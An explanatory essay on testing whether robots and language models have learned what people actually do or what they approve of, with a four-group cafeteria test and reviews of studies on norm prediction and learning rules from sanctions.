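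A robot that forecasts behaviour from ideals will mostly find that people fall short of them, so its forecasts will keep missing in the same direction. This pattern distinguishes the error from random mistakes, which would make people seem better than expected about as often as worse. The remedy is to forecast from a count of what people do.

A robot can also lose credibility if it mistakes what people think they should do for what they actually do. If most visitors to a beach say that people should take their litter home, the robot may tell a newcomer that everyone here does. She can see the litter, so she has less reason to believe the robot when it tells her where it is dangerous to swim.

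## Checking which kind of norm a system has learned

A designer who has recorded what people do separately from what they approve of still needs to check that the system has learned both. Overall accuracy is a poor check because a system can score well after learning only what people do. Suppose a cafeteria robot is asked whether diners should follow each of 100 practices, and for 90 of them people mostly do what they think one should do and avoid what they think one shouldn't. A robot that has learned only how common each practice is, and answers "should" for common ones and "should not" for rare ones, will score 90%. It will fail on the other ten, where what people do differs from what they approve of, and only those ten can show which kind of norm it has learned. A larger test with the same proportions would give the same score.

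### Four groups of cases

A designer can expose the error by sorting the practices by both kinds of norm and scoring each group separately. A practice counts as approved if most people say one should do it, and as disapproved if most say one should not. The designer then asks the system two questions about every practice: "How many of 100 diners here do this?" and "Should a diner here do this?" The table shows how many answers two faulty systems would get right, one that has learned only what people do and one that has learned only what they approve of.

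| Group | Example | Cases | Practice only: "do" | Practice only: "should" | Approval only: "do" | Approval only: "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and approved | Returning a tray | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Common and disapproved | Taking calls at the table | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rare and approved | Wiping the table | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rare and disapproved | Eating from a stranger's plate | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
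| All | | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

Each system gets 90% on the question it can't really answer. If the designer averages the scores of the four groups instead, each gets 50% on that question, the same as chance.

Real systems will probably learn a mix of descriptive and injunctive norms. People's idea of what is "normal" blends the average and the ideal, and a system that has learned such a blend might estimate that 45 diners wipe their tables when 20 do. The designer can catch this by recording how far each estimate is from the true count and whether it errs towards what people approve of.

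The four groups leave out practices that people regard as optional. The test should include some that are common, such as taking milk, and some that are rare, such as eating dessert first, because they show whether a system turns habits into duties. A system that answers "should" for milk and "should not" for dessert is confusing how often people do something with whether they think it should be done.

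Six cases are also too few to judge a group. If a system gets five right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If it gets 45 of 50 right, the range is about 78% to 97%. Practices where conduct and opinion differ are hard to find by chance, but a designer can ask people "What do most people here do that they shouldn't?" and "What should people here do that hardly anyone does?" A survey and a count can then confirm the suggestions. The designer should keep these practices out of the system's training data, or the system may only be repeating answers it has seen.

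A system can also answer both questions correctly and then act on the answer to the wrong question. The designer should therefore run it through a simulated lunch to see whether it wipes the tables, takes calls at them or urges anyone to have milk.

### Asking a language model instead of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so a designer might ask one for a robot's norms instead of running a survey. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* provides the best evidence that this could work. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each of 555 combinations of behavior and situation, such as laughing at a job interview. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages and were off by an average of 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 9.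 All 555 human participants were further from the averages than GPT-4.5 was. Three newer models each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict an average while participants gave their own ratings. A participant whose rating differs from the average may just have a different opinion. But the result shows that the models predicted well what Americans on average consider appropriate.

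This study measures approval in the broad sense, not how often people do each thing. People seldom fight in church and also disapprove of it, so a model that had learned only what people usually do could do well on many of the 555 combinations. Some of the errors suggest that this happens. All four models rated kissing at the movies between 1.5 and 3 points too high, and the researchers suspect that films and books show it more often than real audiences welcome it. Other errors don't fit this explanation. GPT-4.5 rated running in one's own room, which few people do, almost 3 points too high. Sorting the errors into the four groups would require a count of how often Americans do each thing.

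Asking a second model is a weak check on the first. When one model rated a behavior too high, the others tended to do so too, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

Models are much less reliable about differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also predicted only weakly which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the researchers named no society, each model's answers were closest, or second closest, to those it gave for the United States.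 A designer in Algeria who relied on such a model would learn something about Algerian norms, but would probably miss much of what distinguishes them from norms elsewhere.

### Averages that drift towards the ideal

A designer could also ask a model what people usually do. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found that the answer can depend on how one asks. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each. In one version, glubbing was healthy and longer hours earned better grades; in another, it was harmful and shorter hours did.

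When the researchers asked for the average, GPT-4 came close to the true figure in both versions. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 for healthy glubbing and 36.5 for harmful glubbing. Without grades, the two questions produced similar answers. GPT-4 could therefore report practice accurately, but the ideal influenced its answers to the looser question.

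A further experiment on real topics is less convincing. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for topics such as hours of television a day. For 24 of 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average, which they take as evidence of the same pull. But for 32 of the topics the first number was between 2.4 and 6, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was lower than the average for 30 topics, so if GPT-4 tended to answer with small numbers, its first number would often be on the ideal side by chance.

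GPT-4's ideals were also stricter than people's. It gave zero as the ideal for 19 topics, whereas people in an earlier study did so for only one. For example, people thought that ideally about 14% of high school students would drink underage. A robot that used GPT-4's ideals instead of a survey would underestimate its community's tolerance.

To estimate how many diners return their trays, it is better to ask a model once for the percentage and check it against a real count than to have the model play a diner 100 times and count the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where every option should have come up equally often, models trained to follow instructions chose the same option in more than 94% of calls. So if 60% of diners return their trays, 100 simulated diners might all return theirs.

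### Models that answer both questions

Several studies from 2026 put both questions to the same model about the same situation, as the four-group test does. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. They asked six models who was likely to be chosen, for example for a job interview, and who should be. Their score is the share of scenarios in which a model treated the two people equally when asked who should be chosen, minus the share in which it did so when asked who was likely to be chosen. A model scores high if it predicts discrimination but recommends equal treatment.

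Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, so it gave equal answers slightly more often when asked what would happen. Its score rose to about zero when the researchers removed an instruction to choose one candidate.

These scores show that a model's answers differ between the two questions, but not that either answer is right, since the candidates were invented and nobody chose between them. The four-group test avoids this problem because the designer can compare the model's answers with a count and a survey. In the study, removing a single word from the prompt could shift a model's score by as much as 0.46 and change the ranking of the models. When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favored whichever came first. A designer running the four-group test should ask each question in several wordings and vary the order of the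 answers.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, had human answers for comparison. For 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm, 871 American raters judged what observers would do and what they should do. The raters expected people to gossip about a violation but thought they shouldn't, which puts gossip in the common and disapproved group. When the observer was a stranger to the person breaking the norm, doing nothing made up 60% of the answers.

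The six models tested expected more punishment than the raters did, and some predicted far more gossip. When asked what people should do, the models shifted from gossip to confronting the person, while the raters still preferred restraint. For friends and acquaintances, the models also matched the raters less well on "should" than on "would", though the size of that gap is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of scores for "would". The raters' "would" answers are empirical expectations, so a model that differs from them might occasionally be closer to what people really do.

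*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) also asks models about their own conduct. Six models read scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and answered whether it is right to report it, whether people report it and whether "you" report it. They nearly always answered that reporting was right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. Their own decisions followed their judgments of what was right.

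The gap between the models' predictions and their own decisions is mostly desirable in a robot, although the researchers regard it as a problem. A robot needs different norms for making predictions and for choosing its own actions. But the question "Is it right?" brings out the model's moral view, which may be stricter than the community's. For example, most people might not want a robot to report a shove between two brothers. *Beyond Right and Wrong* found that models favored confrontation in cases where people favored restraint. Before a designer gives a robot a language model's rules for correcting people, the designer should consult the people it will correct.

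### Learning a rule from how others react

The studies described so far test what models learned from text. A robot in a new workplace also has to learn local rules that no text contains. On the view that identifies norms by whom a community punishes, the robot should be able to learn these rules from sanctions, because sanctions distinguish rules from habits. Two experiments test whether language models can learn rules this way.

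*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated grid laid out as places such as a cafe or a clothing store. The model controls a newcomer who joins five to nine scripted agents. The community has one hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue must take. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary rules so that models couldn't know them from training. Any agent can break the rule, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on that agent.

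The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own goals, and it writes down what it believes the rule is. It then must complete new tasks using only its final belief. The researchers arranged each task so that the shortest route would break the rule. An attempt succeeds if the newcomer reaches all its goals without ever breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Successful attempts in a familiar layout |
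|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0% to 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the rule | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 rules) | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. The human figure uses the best person's result for each rule, so it shows that people can solve the tasks, but it isn't an average.

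The models' beliefs about a rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this, but gave up the belief only when it was penalized with a red X itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes. A robot that learned like GPT-5.6 Sol would have to annoy people by breaking their rules in order to learn them. Training a small model on some rules raised its success on others only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching.

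NormGym also includes a small test of whether a model confuses habits with rules. Li and colleagues took the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody punished. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules, and it never named the habit as the rule. This is encouraging, because a system that learned only frequencies would have taken the habit for a rule. But the test covers only one model and rules it had already learned perfectly.

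*Reading the Room* had a less favorable result. Wynn and colleagues had language models debate difficult exam questions. Two established members followed one of 48 hidden rules about how to write, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with a made-up word. If a newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response," so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

A newcomer that could only look back at the last ten debates almost never learned the rule, even when it was a leading model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edited the newcomer's answer before sending it. They tried four designs, from one that imitated the others' style to one that compared answers the group had accepted with answers it had ignored. The added components helped a great deal, although the results varied between rules and models.

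The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lowercase. Models that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. Designs that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less, but didn't solve the problem. In one case, the only rule was to include a symbol, but the model's written description also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

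Wynn and colleagues gave copying a downside by limiting answers to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Earlier research had found that young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them. The models, by contrast, did worse on both the exam questions and the rule, and the strongest fell by more than half on each. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, although the word limit alone may explain part of the fall.

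A red X in NormGym marks the exact move that broke the rule, while "No response." in the other experiment doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. A newcomer that copies everything gets a reply each time, so it never learns that half of what it copied was unnecessary. A cafeteria robot that queues and praises the milk because the diners do both could make the same mistake if nobody ever objected. One remedy is to have the robot leave out one copied habit at a time, where this can't harm or offend anyone, and see whether people react.

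Real cafeterias are harder settings than either experiment. Li and colleagues note that the rules in their experiment never changed and that sanctions were public and immediate, whereas a diner's frown may come late or be aimed at someone else.

### Checks after deployment

A robot will also meet situations that no test included. Complaints and corrections can help a designer find the remaining errors, as long as the robot logs what it did and whether it relied on what people usually do or on what they approve of.

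| What happens | Likely error | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the robot corrects ask why | It took a habit for a duty | Ask how many people think one should do it |
| People object to something that the robot does and many diners also do | It took a common violation for a permission | Ask the people whom the rule protects |
| People object to something that no diner does | It never learned a prohibition | Ask about every similar action the robot can take |
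| The robot corrects the same person or job again and again | It missed a difference in roles | Compare with the staff list |
| Its forecasts of good behavior are regularly too high | It took ideals for practice | Count again |

Diners don't know what the robot predicted, so the forecasting error rarely leads to complaints, and the designer has to look for it in the log.

If a supervisor tells the robot to stop reminding people about trays, the robot can obey her for the moment, but the designer should record who gave the instruction and ask others before changing the rule.

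Some people, such as the cleaners, may not feel free to complain, so the designer could pick twenty of the robot's decisions at random each week, including ones that caused no trouble, and ask people who were present whether the robot did the right thing.

A new survey is worthwhile when the place changes, for instance when the cafeteria moves its tray rack, new staff arrive or management issues a written rule. It is also worthwhile some weeks after the robot starts correcting people, because its remarks may have changed what they accept. A sudden change in the daily count of trays is another reason to ask again, but not a reason to change the robot's rule before people have answered.

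The designer should use the same wording each time, because a different result may otherwise reflect only a change in the question. Small changes may also be due to chance. If 65 of 100 people opposed calls at the table last year and 55 of another 100 oppose them now, opinion may not have changed at all. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the difference is at least about 14 points.

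The designer should repeat the four-group test with updated groups after each survey and each change of language model. If most diners have started wiping their tables, wiping now belongs in the same group as returning trays, and a robot that knows only what is common will judge it correctly.
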